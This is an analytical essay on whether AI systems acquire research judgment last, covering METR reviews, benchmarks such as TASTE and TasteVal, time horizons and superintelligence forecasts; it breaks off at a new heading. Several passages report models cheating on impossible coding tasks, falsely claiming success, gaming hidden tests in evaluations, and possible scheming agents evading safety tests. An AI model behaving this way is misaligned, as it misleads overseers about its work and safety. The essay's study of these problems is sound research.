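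Before METR's visit, outsiders depended mainly on what Anthropic chose to publish, including surveys of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and in one case Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

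The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a more uncertain private version, with a central estimate just below 2 and an admission that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy made 2 an important dividing line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

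Anthropic has disclosed more than it had to, and the errors METR found are known partly because the company gave METR access. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. It also considers the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting how automation will develop. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations regular access to monitor measures such as the automation index. They could usefully start by rating a sample of the tasks and comparing their ratings with Claude's.

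### Decisions that people keep

In a 2026 risk assessment of agents working inside four frontier laboratories, METR found no evidence that any laboratory relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Kanke cites this finding and considers the step that laboratories have not delegated to be close to what researchers call taste.

The finding fits the view that AI acquires judgment last, but it concerns only the largest decisions. Much of research judgment consists of smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next or whether a strange result is a bug. An agent that leads a task from a high-level prompt makes many of these decisions, and Anthropic's agents now lead about a quarter of the work. Laboratories may therefore be handing over the smaller decisions first, without anyone having decided to delegate them.

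Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because Google DeepMind counted code changes and Anthropic counted research and development tasks. Steering a code change can range from choosing what to build to correcting a misunderstood instruction, and only some of that is research judgment.

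Laboratories could keep decisions about research agendas and budgets from AI for reasons unrelated to ability. They keep the same decisions from most of their human researchers, including some with excellent taste, because someone has to answer to the board for a budget. Another reason is trust, since an agent with poor motives could do more damage by choosing a laboratory's research direction than by writing one bad program, and the damage would be harder to notice. This concern is especially serious in alignment, where an agent might decide how closely to study systems like itself. Some managers may also just be used to making these decisions.

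Keeping a human officially responsible for a decision can also hide how much of it has already been delegated to AI. If a research lead asks a model for ten possible projects and approves one, the records show a human decision whether the model supplied most of the judgment or the lead rejected nine bad ideas that the model could not tell from the good one.

Direct tests suggest that inability is at least part of the explanation. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work related to AI research. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design a single evaluation that METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Habit and mistrust can't explain those results, because METR had given the models the work. But companies have stronger models internally,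 so the gap between models and people may be smaller inside a laboratory.

A laboratory could separate ability from trust by letting agents choose some of its small projects. Staff and agents could each propose 30 projects with equal budgets, and the people who carried out the projects and judged the results would not know who had proposed each one. If the agents' projects did as well as the staff's, the laboratory would learn that it was keeping those decisions for reasons other than ability. Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for methods, using a score to determine which side did better. Judges of whole projects would have to decide which findings mattered, and experienced safety researchers working alone agreed on that kind of question only 53% of the time.

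## Whether judgment looks weak because it is hard to measure

When experienced researchers barely agree on which projects matter, a model's low score on a test of judgment may reflect a poor answer key as much as poor judgment. Even a model with excellent judgment would lose some marks. Benchmarks also mostly contain work that is easy to score, which makes execution look like most of research. But part of the gap between execution and judgment is real. Developers train models on work they can score automatically, so execution improves faster.

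If the training effect is the main reason judgment looks weak, then judgment really is behind and will probably stay behind until developers find a way to reward it. If the main reason is coverage, benchmark scores overstate how much research AI can take over. If it is noise, models may already have more judgment than the tests can detect.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good test of the coverage effect because the same piece of work can get both an automatic score and a human verdict. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed those developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the solutions and judged that the projects could not accept any of them without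 substantial extra work, including the four that had passed the tests.

All four solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each solution, about a third of the time the original work took. Apart from faults in the main function, solutions that passed the developers' tests had about as many problems as those that failed, so passing was little guide to the quality of the rest of the work. But the review covered only one model on a few tasks, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

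METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software, each with tests that grade the solution. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, reviewed 296 solutions by five models released in 2024 and 2025. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests, even after the study adjusted for their inconsistency.

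That allowance shows the noise effect on a small scale. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval scored 50%. On average, approval was 35 percentage points below the test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below afterwards, so nearly a third of the apparent gap came from the reviewers.

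METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, while a human developer normally revises after feedback. Many of the rejections were also for untidy code, which has little to do with research judgment. Still, tests missed much of what the maintainers wanted, even in software, where testing is unusually easy.

Alignment research has the same problem and fewer tests. In a more cautiously titled version of their study of ten alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen and colleagues warn that their results cover only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not carry over to open-ended research. They checked for lost capability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and did not test whether the fixes would survive extensive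 further training on other tasks. An agent that tops such a leaderboard has done useful work, but the leaderboard can't show how much of the alignment problem it covers.

### Falling behind or staying behind

The training effect should make scored work improve faster than unscored work. In METR's larger comparison, approval by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error was 5.5 points, so this is weak evidence. Among models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of an effect. METR's earlier study also left open the possibility that agents were improving at documentation and code quality about as fast as at passing tests, but from a lower starting point.

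Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and argue that most attempts to measure progress towards self-improving AI look only at verifiable tasks. Their main new evidence is the experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues in which expert reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers written at one point in time can show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models, which could show whether the gap is growing.

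Better evidence of growth comes from work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 80% probability. He finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Some of the gap may be forecasting error, since the ratios compare extrapolated horizons with measured ones. Internal tasks may also be harder because they depend on context that nobody wrote down, which would make them a poor measure of judgment.

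One result suggests the opposite. Withholding the score on TasteVal reduced a newer model's efficiency by no larger a percentage than an older model's.

The training effect shows more directly when someone finds a way to score a skill that models lacked and trains them on it. GPT-4.1 was poor at predicting which research ideas would work until Wen, Si and colleagues trained it on known outcomes, so its earlier weakness came at least partly from a lack of suitable training. METR's 2025 study raises the possibility that language models could also supply rewards for messier work by judging it. If they judged well enough, the training effect would weaken even without an objective score.

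### Correcting TASTE for noisy answers

TASTE tests whether models can predict which of two safety proposals a researcher preferred. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, and other researchers matched them an estimated 77% of the time. Because the labels contain mistakes, neither figure measures how often the model or the researchers were right. The correction below uses Baig and colleagues' figures, but they did not calculate it.

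Suppose that each pair has a better proposal, that the labels and the other researchers pick it equally often, and that their mistakes are independent. Call the share they get right *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An agreement of 77% gives a *p* of about 87%. The model's accuracy, *q*, follows in the same way from how often it matches the labels:

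match = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

With a match of 60%, *q* is about 64%, so the model is somewhat better than its score. The researchers are better than their score by a larger margin, so the gap between them and the model grows from 17 points to 23. Noise pulls every score towards 50%, so the scores understate both the model's ability and its distance from the researchers.

A test with noisier labels would have hidden the difference almost completely. Researchers who judged the proposals alone agreed 53% of the time, which by the same formula means each was right about 62% of the time. A perfect judge would then match their preferences only 62% of the time, and a model with an accuracy of 64% would match them 53% of the time. On such a test, good judgment could look weak because it would take a very large sample to distinguish it from guessing.

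The assumption that labels and researchers are equally accurate is probably wrong. Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest preferences as labels, so the labels are likely to be the more accurate of the two. The comparison with other researchers adds noise of its own, because it often combines scores from two people who may use the scale differently. The result depends only slightly on this assumption:

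| Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of other researchers | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 60% |
| 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 87% | 87% | 64% |
| 77% | 100% | 69% |

In every row, the model's lead over guessing is 37% of the researchers' lead. Independent mistakes in the labels shrink both leads in the same proportion, so no amount of such noise can make a model that is behind the researchers look level with them.

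The small sample is a bigger problem. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. If the labels are right 87% of the time, that corresponds to an accuracy between 50% and 77%. The researchers' figure comes from 85 pairs, and its interval of 68% to 86% corresponds to an accuracy between 80% and 92%. The two accuracy ranges do not overlap, but the uncertainty is wider than they suggest because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

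Claude Fable 5's score also benefits from selection, since it was the best of 19 models. If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both versions.

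The models' scores also depended on their instructions. Fable 5 scored 46% without the scoring guide the human raters had used and 60% with it. The highest score among five leading models, under any instructions, was 66%, by Kimi K3, which had the guide and examples of the researchers' past preferences. The same correction raises that score to 72%, still well below 87%, and some of Kimi K3's gain may come from learning what particular people liked. Noisy labels and poor instructions therefore explain some of the models' apparent weakness, but not all of it.

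### When a clean score changes the subject

The obvious way to avoid noisy answers is to use a test with an objective score. But once a part of judgment can be scored that way, it may no longer be what people meant by judgment.

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste broadly but measure only the experimental part. Each TasteVal task must have a continuous score, and an expert must be able to make good progress on it within the GPU budget. These requirements are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude yes-or-no questions, problems on which a good researcher might make no progress for months, and projects whose best outcome is to learn that the original question was confused.

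The narrowing matters when people use the estimate in forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put theirs into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project to illustrate its implications. The probability that improvements in taste alone could set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They say this holds only if the benchmark reflects experimental taste in frontier research and the recent trend continues. A reader who sees only the forecast could easily miss how much it depends on eight tasks with quick feedback.

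This worry can also become an excuse for dismissing evidence of progress. If people stop calling a skill judgment as soon as a machine scores well at it, judgment will come last by definition, and no measurement could count against the claim. Researchers can guard against this by deciding in advance which skills are part of judgment and keeping to that list. Designing experiments was considered part of research judgment before TasteVal existed, so Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the experts counts as progress in judgment, however it ranks on the other parts.

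Another check is whether a high score carries over to decisions outside the test. Claude Opus 5 fails this check because it roughly equalled the experts on TasteVal but scored near chance on TASTE. The two tests might measure different skills, or one of them might measure its skill badly. In either case, a laboratory shouldn't summarize the model's judgment with one score.

Cotton-Barratt argues that if agents take over alignment experiments before they can do conceptual work, people who specify better metrics for the agents to measure or improve will become more valuable. Cotton-Barratt also suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research, which automated researchers could then target. Since models improve fastest on what developers can score, such benchmarks would help them get better at conceptual work. But models trained on a flawed benchmark would pick up its flaws, and people are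 least likely to notice flaws in this kind of work.

### Errors that reviewers share

The correction for TASTE assumed that researchers make independent mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, they agree even when they are wrong, and the agreement rate overstates their accuracy.

Suppose the field prefers the worse proposal in 20% of pairs, perhaps because it overvalues a fashionable technique. The 87% then measures how often a researcher follows the field's opinion, not how often the researcher is right. If the researcher's own mistakes are unrelated to the field's errors, the researcher is right about 72% of the time. Now suppose a model follows the field's opinion in 64% of pairs. It could be right in as many as 84% of pairs if it disagrees with the field wherever the field is wrong, or in as few as 44% if it agrees with the field in all of those cases. It would score 60% on the test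 either way.

If developers trained a model until it predicted the field's opinion perfectly, it would match 87% of the labels, ten points more than other researchers do. It would seem to have superhuman judgment, but it would still be wrong about every pair the field gets wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues base their case against automated alignment on errors of this kind. They distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed. Their examples of the second kind include deciding what an alignment measurement implies about a real system, combining many pieces of evidence, and dividing resources between research directions, which is problem selection on a large scale.

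Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps estimate the probability that the next is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but worry that honest agents and honest reviewers could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

Human researchers also share errors. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Physicists eventually gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think such errors would be harder to detect in automated research.

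Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. If reviewers can recognise the fault in 50 of 100 faulty research papers, and training eliminates those 50 faults, the measured error rate will fall to zero even though half of the faults remain.

Agents also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test can infer that it is being tested for scheming. As agents become more capable, they may produce arguments that no human can follow.

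Copies of one model share training, so they tend to share blind spots, which makes their results harder to combine. Suppose a safety assessment relies on three tests, each of which would miss a scheming agent 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, they could fail together 10% of the time. An assessment that assumed independence would then understate the risk by a factor of 100, even if each test was reported accurately. Shared assumptions are harder to find in a large body of automated research.

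Many current errors are easier to catch than this, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Researchers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. They can similarly plant a known defect in a piece of research and see whether reviewers find it, but this covers only the kinds of defect that somebody has thought of. The argument about undetected errors is therefore hard to confirm or refute directly.

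In most sciences, later results would expose the mistake. Alignment researchers can't count on that, because a developer might release a dangerous system based on a wrong assessment before anyone found the error. Agents would therefore have to do this kind of work well the first time, and training on human approval can't teach them to do so where human judgment is itself wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can judge well and rely on the skill to carry over, but they would have to predict whether it had, since they could not check directly. Or they could improve the supervision, for example by splitting a hard question into parts that people can judge or by having models debate each other. Splitting a question helps only if people can combine the answers, and existing methods have no good way to do this when pieces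 of evidence share errors.

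## Whether judgment is a separate skill or competence at long tasks

Training agents on tasks that people can evaluate will give them good judgment on other kinds of tasks only if the skill carries over, which depends on what kind of ability judgment is.

The separate-skill view holds that judgment is a distinct ability, which may not improve even when everything else does. An AI might write better code, prove harder theorems and carry out longer projects, yet be no better at deciding which projects to carry out. The long-task view holds that judgment is just general competence at tasks that run for months and give feedback late. A six-month project contains hundreds of decisions whose results appear weeks afterwards, and no system could reliably finish such projects while making those decisions badly. If this view is right, models will acquire judgment as they learn to handle longer tasks,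 and nobody will need to train it specifically.

Judgment could come last on either view. Even if it is just competence at long tasks, AI will manage months-long tasks after hour-long ones. The views differ on whether forecasters can predict when AI will acquire judgment by extending the trend in task length, which works only if judgment is not a separate skill.

The long-task view predicts that measures of judgment will rise with the length of task that AI can complete, and that two models that handle equally long tasks will have about equally good judgment. The separate-skill view predicts that such models can differ widely in judgment, and that a model that manages long tasks well can still get a ten-minute decision wrong. In the invented probe project, the leader needed only a few minutes to see which comparison was missing. An agent with good execution and poor judgment could have run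 the experiment for weeks without an execution error and never noticed that the comparison was missing.

### How long a task AI can finish

The standard measure of task length is human working time. To produce METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve, which amounts to

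chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *H* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of ten-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is ten hours. These hours measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

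In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest time-horizon estimates, based on a suite of longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon. METR's earlier suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates became very uncertain near the top of that range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) shows that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. *Robustness check of METR's time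 horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. METR's new suite includes longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, such as submissions built to reveal a hidden test.

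### What a week-long horizon shows about judgment

A week-long time horizon is some evidence of judgment. METR counts only coherent pieces of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. An agent that never noticed it was stuck would fail at such a task.

But a horizon can also grow because an agent makes fewer slips. Suppose a task is a chain of one-hour steps, and a slip on any of them ruins it. To finish a 40-hour task half the time, an agent must get each step right 98.3% of the time. For an 80-hour task it needs 99.1%, so a small gain in reliability doubles the horizon without any improvement in judgment.

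The tasks in METR's earlier suite also had clear goals and automatic scoring, and the people whose times set the human baseline knew little about the project beforehand. A one-week task on that scale is one that would take a capable newcomer a week of following instructions. Such a newcomer mostly lacks judgment, and someone else has already decided that the task is worth a week of work.

Even within the suite, a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

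### Taste and general capability over time

TasteVal allows a more direct test of the long-task view. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's compute multiplier, which measures how efficiently the model chooses experiments, with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Until December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7-point increase on the index. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6-point increase (interval 3.1 to 8.8). Within each period, the multiplier and the index score rose closely together, as expected if experimental taste is part of general competence.

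The change of slope is harder to explain on the long-task view. General progress ran at about 13.5 points a year during the earlier doubling time (15.7 points in 14 months) and about 18.4 points a year more recently (4.6 points in 3.0 months). That speedup accounts for a factor of only 1.4 in the recent acceleration of taste. The remaining factor of 3.4 comes from models gaining more taste with each point.

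Developers may have begun training models on work that resembles research. Or taste may improve quickly once a model can sustain a project for long enough, which would be consistent with the long-task view. Some of the change probably comes from diminishing returns to computing time, which make the multiplier climb faster as models approach the experts. The break may also be an artifact of the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. If a point near the top of the index represents a larger improvement than one near the bottom, the break could shrink or disappear.

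Comparing taste with the time horizon avoids that problem, because hours are a real unit. The horizon's doubling time is 3.6 months, well inside the interval for the multiplier's recent doubling time of 3.0 months. The two have therefore grown at about the same rate lately, which fits the view that judgment is competence at long tasks. Their earlier rates may have differed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for the horizon since 2019, possibly falling to four in 2024. The multiplier's earlier doubling time was 14 months, but the interval for that figure runs from 6.6 to 54 months, so the difference may not be real.

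Models have also improved on METR's judgment tasks. Newsroom America reports that models were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year ago, and that Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", although METR's staff still found none of the designs useful. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If judgment improves as models handle longer tasks, a modest improvement seems to require a large increase in task length.

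### Models of similar strength

Trends over time are weak evidence for either view, because almost everything about AI improved in the same years. Models from the same few months make a better comparison. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Their multipliers on TasteVal were also nearly equal, so these two similarly strong models showed similar taste on a fixed problem with a known score.

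The same two models differed greatly when they could choose their own questions. In Kanke's study, each proposed 70 experiments inspired by recent papers. Reviewers judged that 42 of GPT-6 Astra's experiments went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of, compared with 7 of Fable 5.1's. On this measure, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol together led Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 by 48 percentage points (interval 29 to 66), and they led on all seven papers. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, had 13 such experiments, more than either Claude model.

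That looks like a difference in taste that general capability does not explain, but it may be more a difference in style than in quality. The four larger models all proposed about the same share of experiments that were sound, valuable and new. Reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments.

General strength did matter for choosing informative experiments. The same two agents ran all the experiments, and Luna's were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's. But only 38% of Luna's sound experiments produced evidence that bore clearly on the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's.

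The view that judgment is just competence at long tasks explains proposal judging least well. Most models scored near chance on TASTE, although the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and tasks of that length are well within the time horizon of any leading model. TASTE's results come from a single point in time, so they can't show that proposal judging has stood still while execution improved.

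A defender of the long-task view could reply that ten minutes is the wrong measure, because the researcher draws on years of experience and nobody finds out whether a proposal was good until months later. That is reasonable, but it changes the theory, which would then depend on how long the feedback takes. METR's horizon measures how long the work takes, so a longer horizon would no longer be a reason to expect better choices of problem.

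### One general factor?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor. If AI models had a general factor that included judgment, the view that judgment is a separate skill would be hard to defend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, built a statistical framework that combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models. Such a scale makes sense only if models' scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Even then, it can reveal little about abilities the benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the speed-up it measured may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

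A single score also hides differences among tasks that are easy to verify. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on Lee's mathematics index but 164 on the software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If one model's mathematics and coding scores can differ by several points, its level of judgment could differ from both.

Differences in release date would inflate any general factor found across models. If laboratories improved coding and judgment through unrelated kinds of training, newer models would still be better at both. The two scores would then correlate strongly across models from 2023 to 2026, and an analyst would find a single factor even though the improvements had separate causes. A fair study would have to include tests of judgment and compare models released at about the same time. Its sample would be small because few leading models come out in any given season.

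### Taste in forecasts of superintelligence

Forecasters have to take a position on this question, even if they don't state it. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, treats research taste as separate from coding. Faster coding lets a laboratory run more experiments until it runs short of computing power. Taste multiplies what it learns from that computing power.

Better taste helps to produce better models, which have better taste. In a taste-only singularity, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed take less time than the one before. Whether that happens depends on whether taste improves faster than research gets harder. As a simplified example, suppose each further point on the Epoch index takes 12% more experimental work than the last (an invented figure). If taste doubles every 8 points, it grows by about 9%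 per point, so each point takes about 3% longer than the last and progress slows. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, it grows by about 16% per point, so each point takes about 4% less time and progress speeds up.

Eight points is roughly the rate that Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters for the model implied in August 2026. By substituting 4.6, Jaffe and Sherburn raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, from 2030.5 to 2028.9. The probability of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They describe these as naive extrapolations, which rest on four assumptions:

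1. Taste keeps doubling every 4.6 points for as long as the forecast runs.
2. The parts of taste that TasteVal does not measure, such as problem selection, improve equally fast.
3. Taste rises as fast per point in frontier research, which uses many GPUs in parallel, as it does in tasks on a single GPU.
4. Kokotajlo's other parameters are sound.

The second assumption would hold if every part of judgment came with general competence. If problem selection lags, the 88% is too high, and Jaffe and Sherburn say their forecasts would then be upper bounds. The first assumption is also shaky because it extends a trend less than a year old. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points, taste would be improving only about half as fast as Kokotajlo assumed.

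Jaffe and Sherburn tried the same substitution in a second model, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, AI progress sustains itself if each point on the index raises research effort by more than 0.154 in logarithmic terms, or about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated about 0.09 without counting taste. Taste that doubles every 4.6 points makes computing power for experiments more productive by ln 2/4.6, or 0.151, per point. Adding this gain is enough to pass the threshold for most of the values they consider plausible, provided that AI runs the whole laboratory.

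The result changes if a third of research spending still goes to human researchers. Progress then sustains itself only if the return to researcher quality is in the upper half of its plausible range, and not at all if experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A laboratory that still needed many people to choose its problems might therefore never reach self-sustaining progress, however well its agents designed experiments.

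### Several skills on different schedules

Judgment may instead be a collection of skills that improve at different times. This fits the measurements better than either of the other views. Claude Opus 5 was about level with experts at choosing experiments, ranked first at judging arguments and was near chance at predicting which proposals researchers preferred. If judgment were a single separate skill, the model should have been good or bad at all three. Competence at long tasks doesn't explain the pattern either, because the test it did worst on was short.

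The several-skills view is compatible with much of the long-task view. METR's 2025 comparison found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other domains, including self-driving and computer use, but the horizons were at very different levels. If two skills improve at the same rate and one starts with a time horizon 100 times shorter, it reaches any given level 6.6 doublings later, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling. One general process could therefore improve every part of judgment, with AI acquiring some parts years after others.

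The ratio may not be fixed, which would make the delay harder to predict. The gap Ramez Naam found between benchmark horizons and companies' internal work equals about a year and a half of progress, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. Internal work is not the same as judgment, but the reported growth is a reason not to assume that slower skills follow faster ones at a constant distance.

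The several-skills view is weak because it can fit almost any result if one can choose the skills and their schedules afterwards. To be useful, it has to predict in advance the order in which models acquire the skills. The delay before feedback is an obvious candidate for predicting that order. An experiment on TasteVal returns a score within hours, while a choice of problem may take years to prove right, and models have so far improved in that order.

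The three views disagree about what several feasible studies would find:

| Study | Separate skill | Competence at long tasks | Several skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat TASTE as horizons grow from a week to months | Scores may stay near chance | Scores rise with the horizon | Scores rise later than on TasteVal |
| Train a model only to choose experiments | It also judges proposals better | It improves little elsewhere unless it also handles longer tasks | It improves mainly at choosing experiments |
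| Give many tests of judgment to models with equal horizons | Some models are better on all of them | The models do about equally well | Different models lead on different tests |

The training study would be the most informative, because it changes one skill directly instead of relying on trends that rise together. It would also be the most useful for alignment, because if training on choosing experiments improved proposal judging, developers could use tasks they can score to teach some of the judgment they can't score. TASTE would need many more than its 92 pairs to detect the improvement, and some of its labels would have to come from projects that people had carried out.

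## Why machines learn some skills late

If research judgment consists of several skills that AI acquires at different times, the main factors that might explain the order are how long ago people evolved each skill, whether they can state the rules they follow, how easily a machine can check its attempts, and how much experience there is to learn from. Only some of these factors give a reason to expect AI to acquire judgment last.

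### Old skills and new ones

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but hardly possible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" at seeing and moving. He attributed this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Evolution has refined perception and movement for about a billion years, and people overlook how hard these skills are because they use them without effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec believed it seems difficult only because people have not yet mastered it. His *Ripples and Puddles* dates the procedures that computers took over first to the last ten thousand years.

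Moravec thought machines could acquire the older skills. *The Universal Robot* compares the best robots of its time to the simpler invertebrates and predicts that a thousandfold increase in computing power could give them the senses and movement of a reptile.

Moravec's paradox does not directly explain why machines would acquire research judgment last. People have run controlled experiments for a few centuries and written computer programs for less than one, so both skills are new in evolutionary terms and machines should acquire both early. That prediction changes only if research judgment depends on older abilities. It may, because animals had to decide when to leave an exhausted feeding ground long before people had to decide when to abandon a research project. Moravec held that reasoning works only because much older, unconscious knowledge supports it. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape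 of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor lists judgment, intuition and creativity among the abilities that people evolved rather than developed.

Language models can do worse on skills that children master early than on skills they master late. In *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well models understand other minds, GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children master late, but 62% on a task about seeing and knowing, which they master early. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o and suggests that models learned complex abilities without the simple ones that support them in people. If research judgment needs those simple abilities, a model could pass an exam in experimental method and still lack that judgment. But neither study tested research skills, and models may just have read more about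 emotions than about who can see what.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Suppose a task's difficulty for people were unrelated to its difficulty for machines, with 100 tasks in each of the four combinations of easy and hard. Ignoring the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both would leave 200 tasks, each easy for one and hard for the other, and the paradox would seem to always hold.

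Narayanan's other main example is computer vision, which people used to cite as proof of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning dramatically improved object recognition. Most of the scientific ideas already existed when Moravec wrote his book in 1988, but researchers had not yet run them on GPUs. The evolutionary age of vision was essentially the same in both years, so it can't explain why machines learned the skill when they did.

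### Knowing more than one can tell

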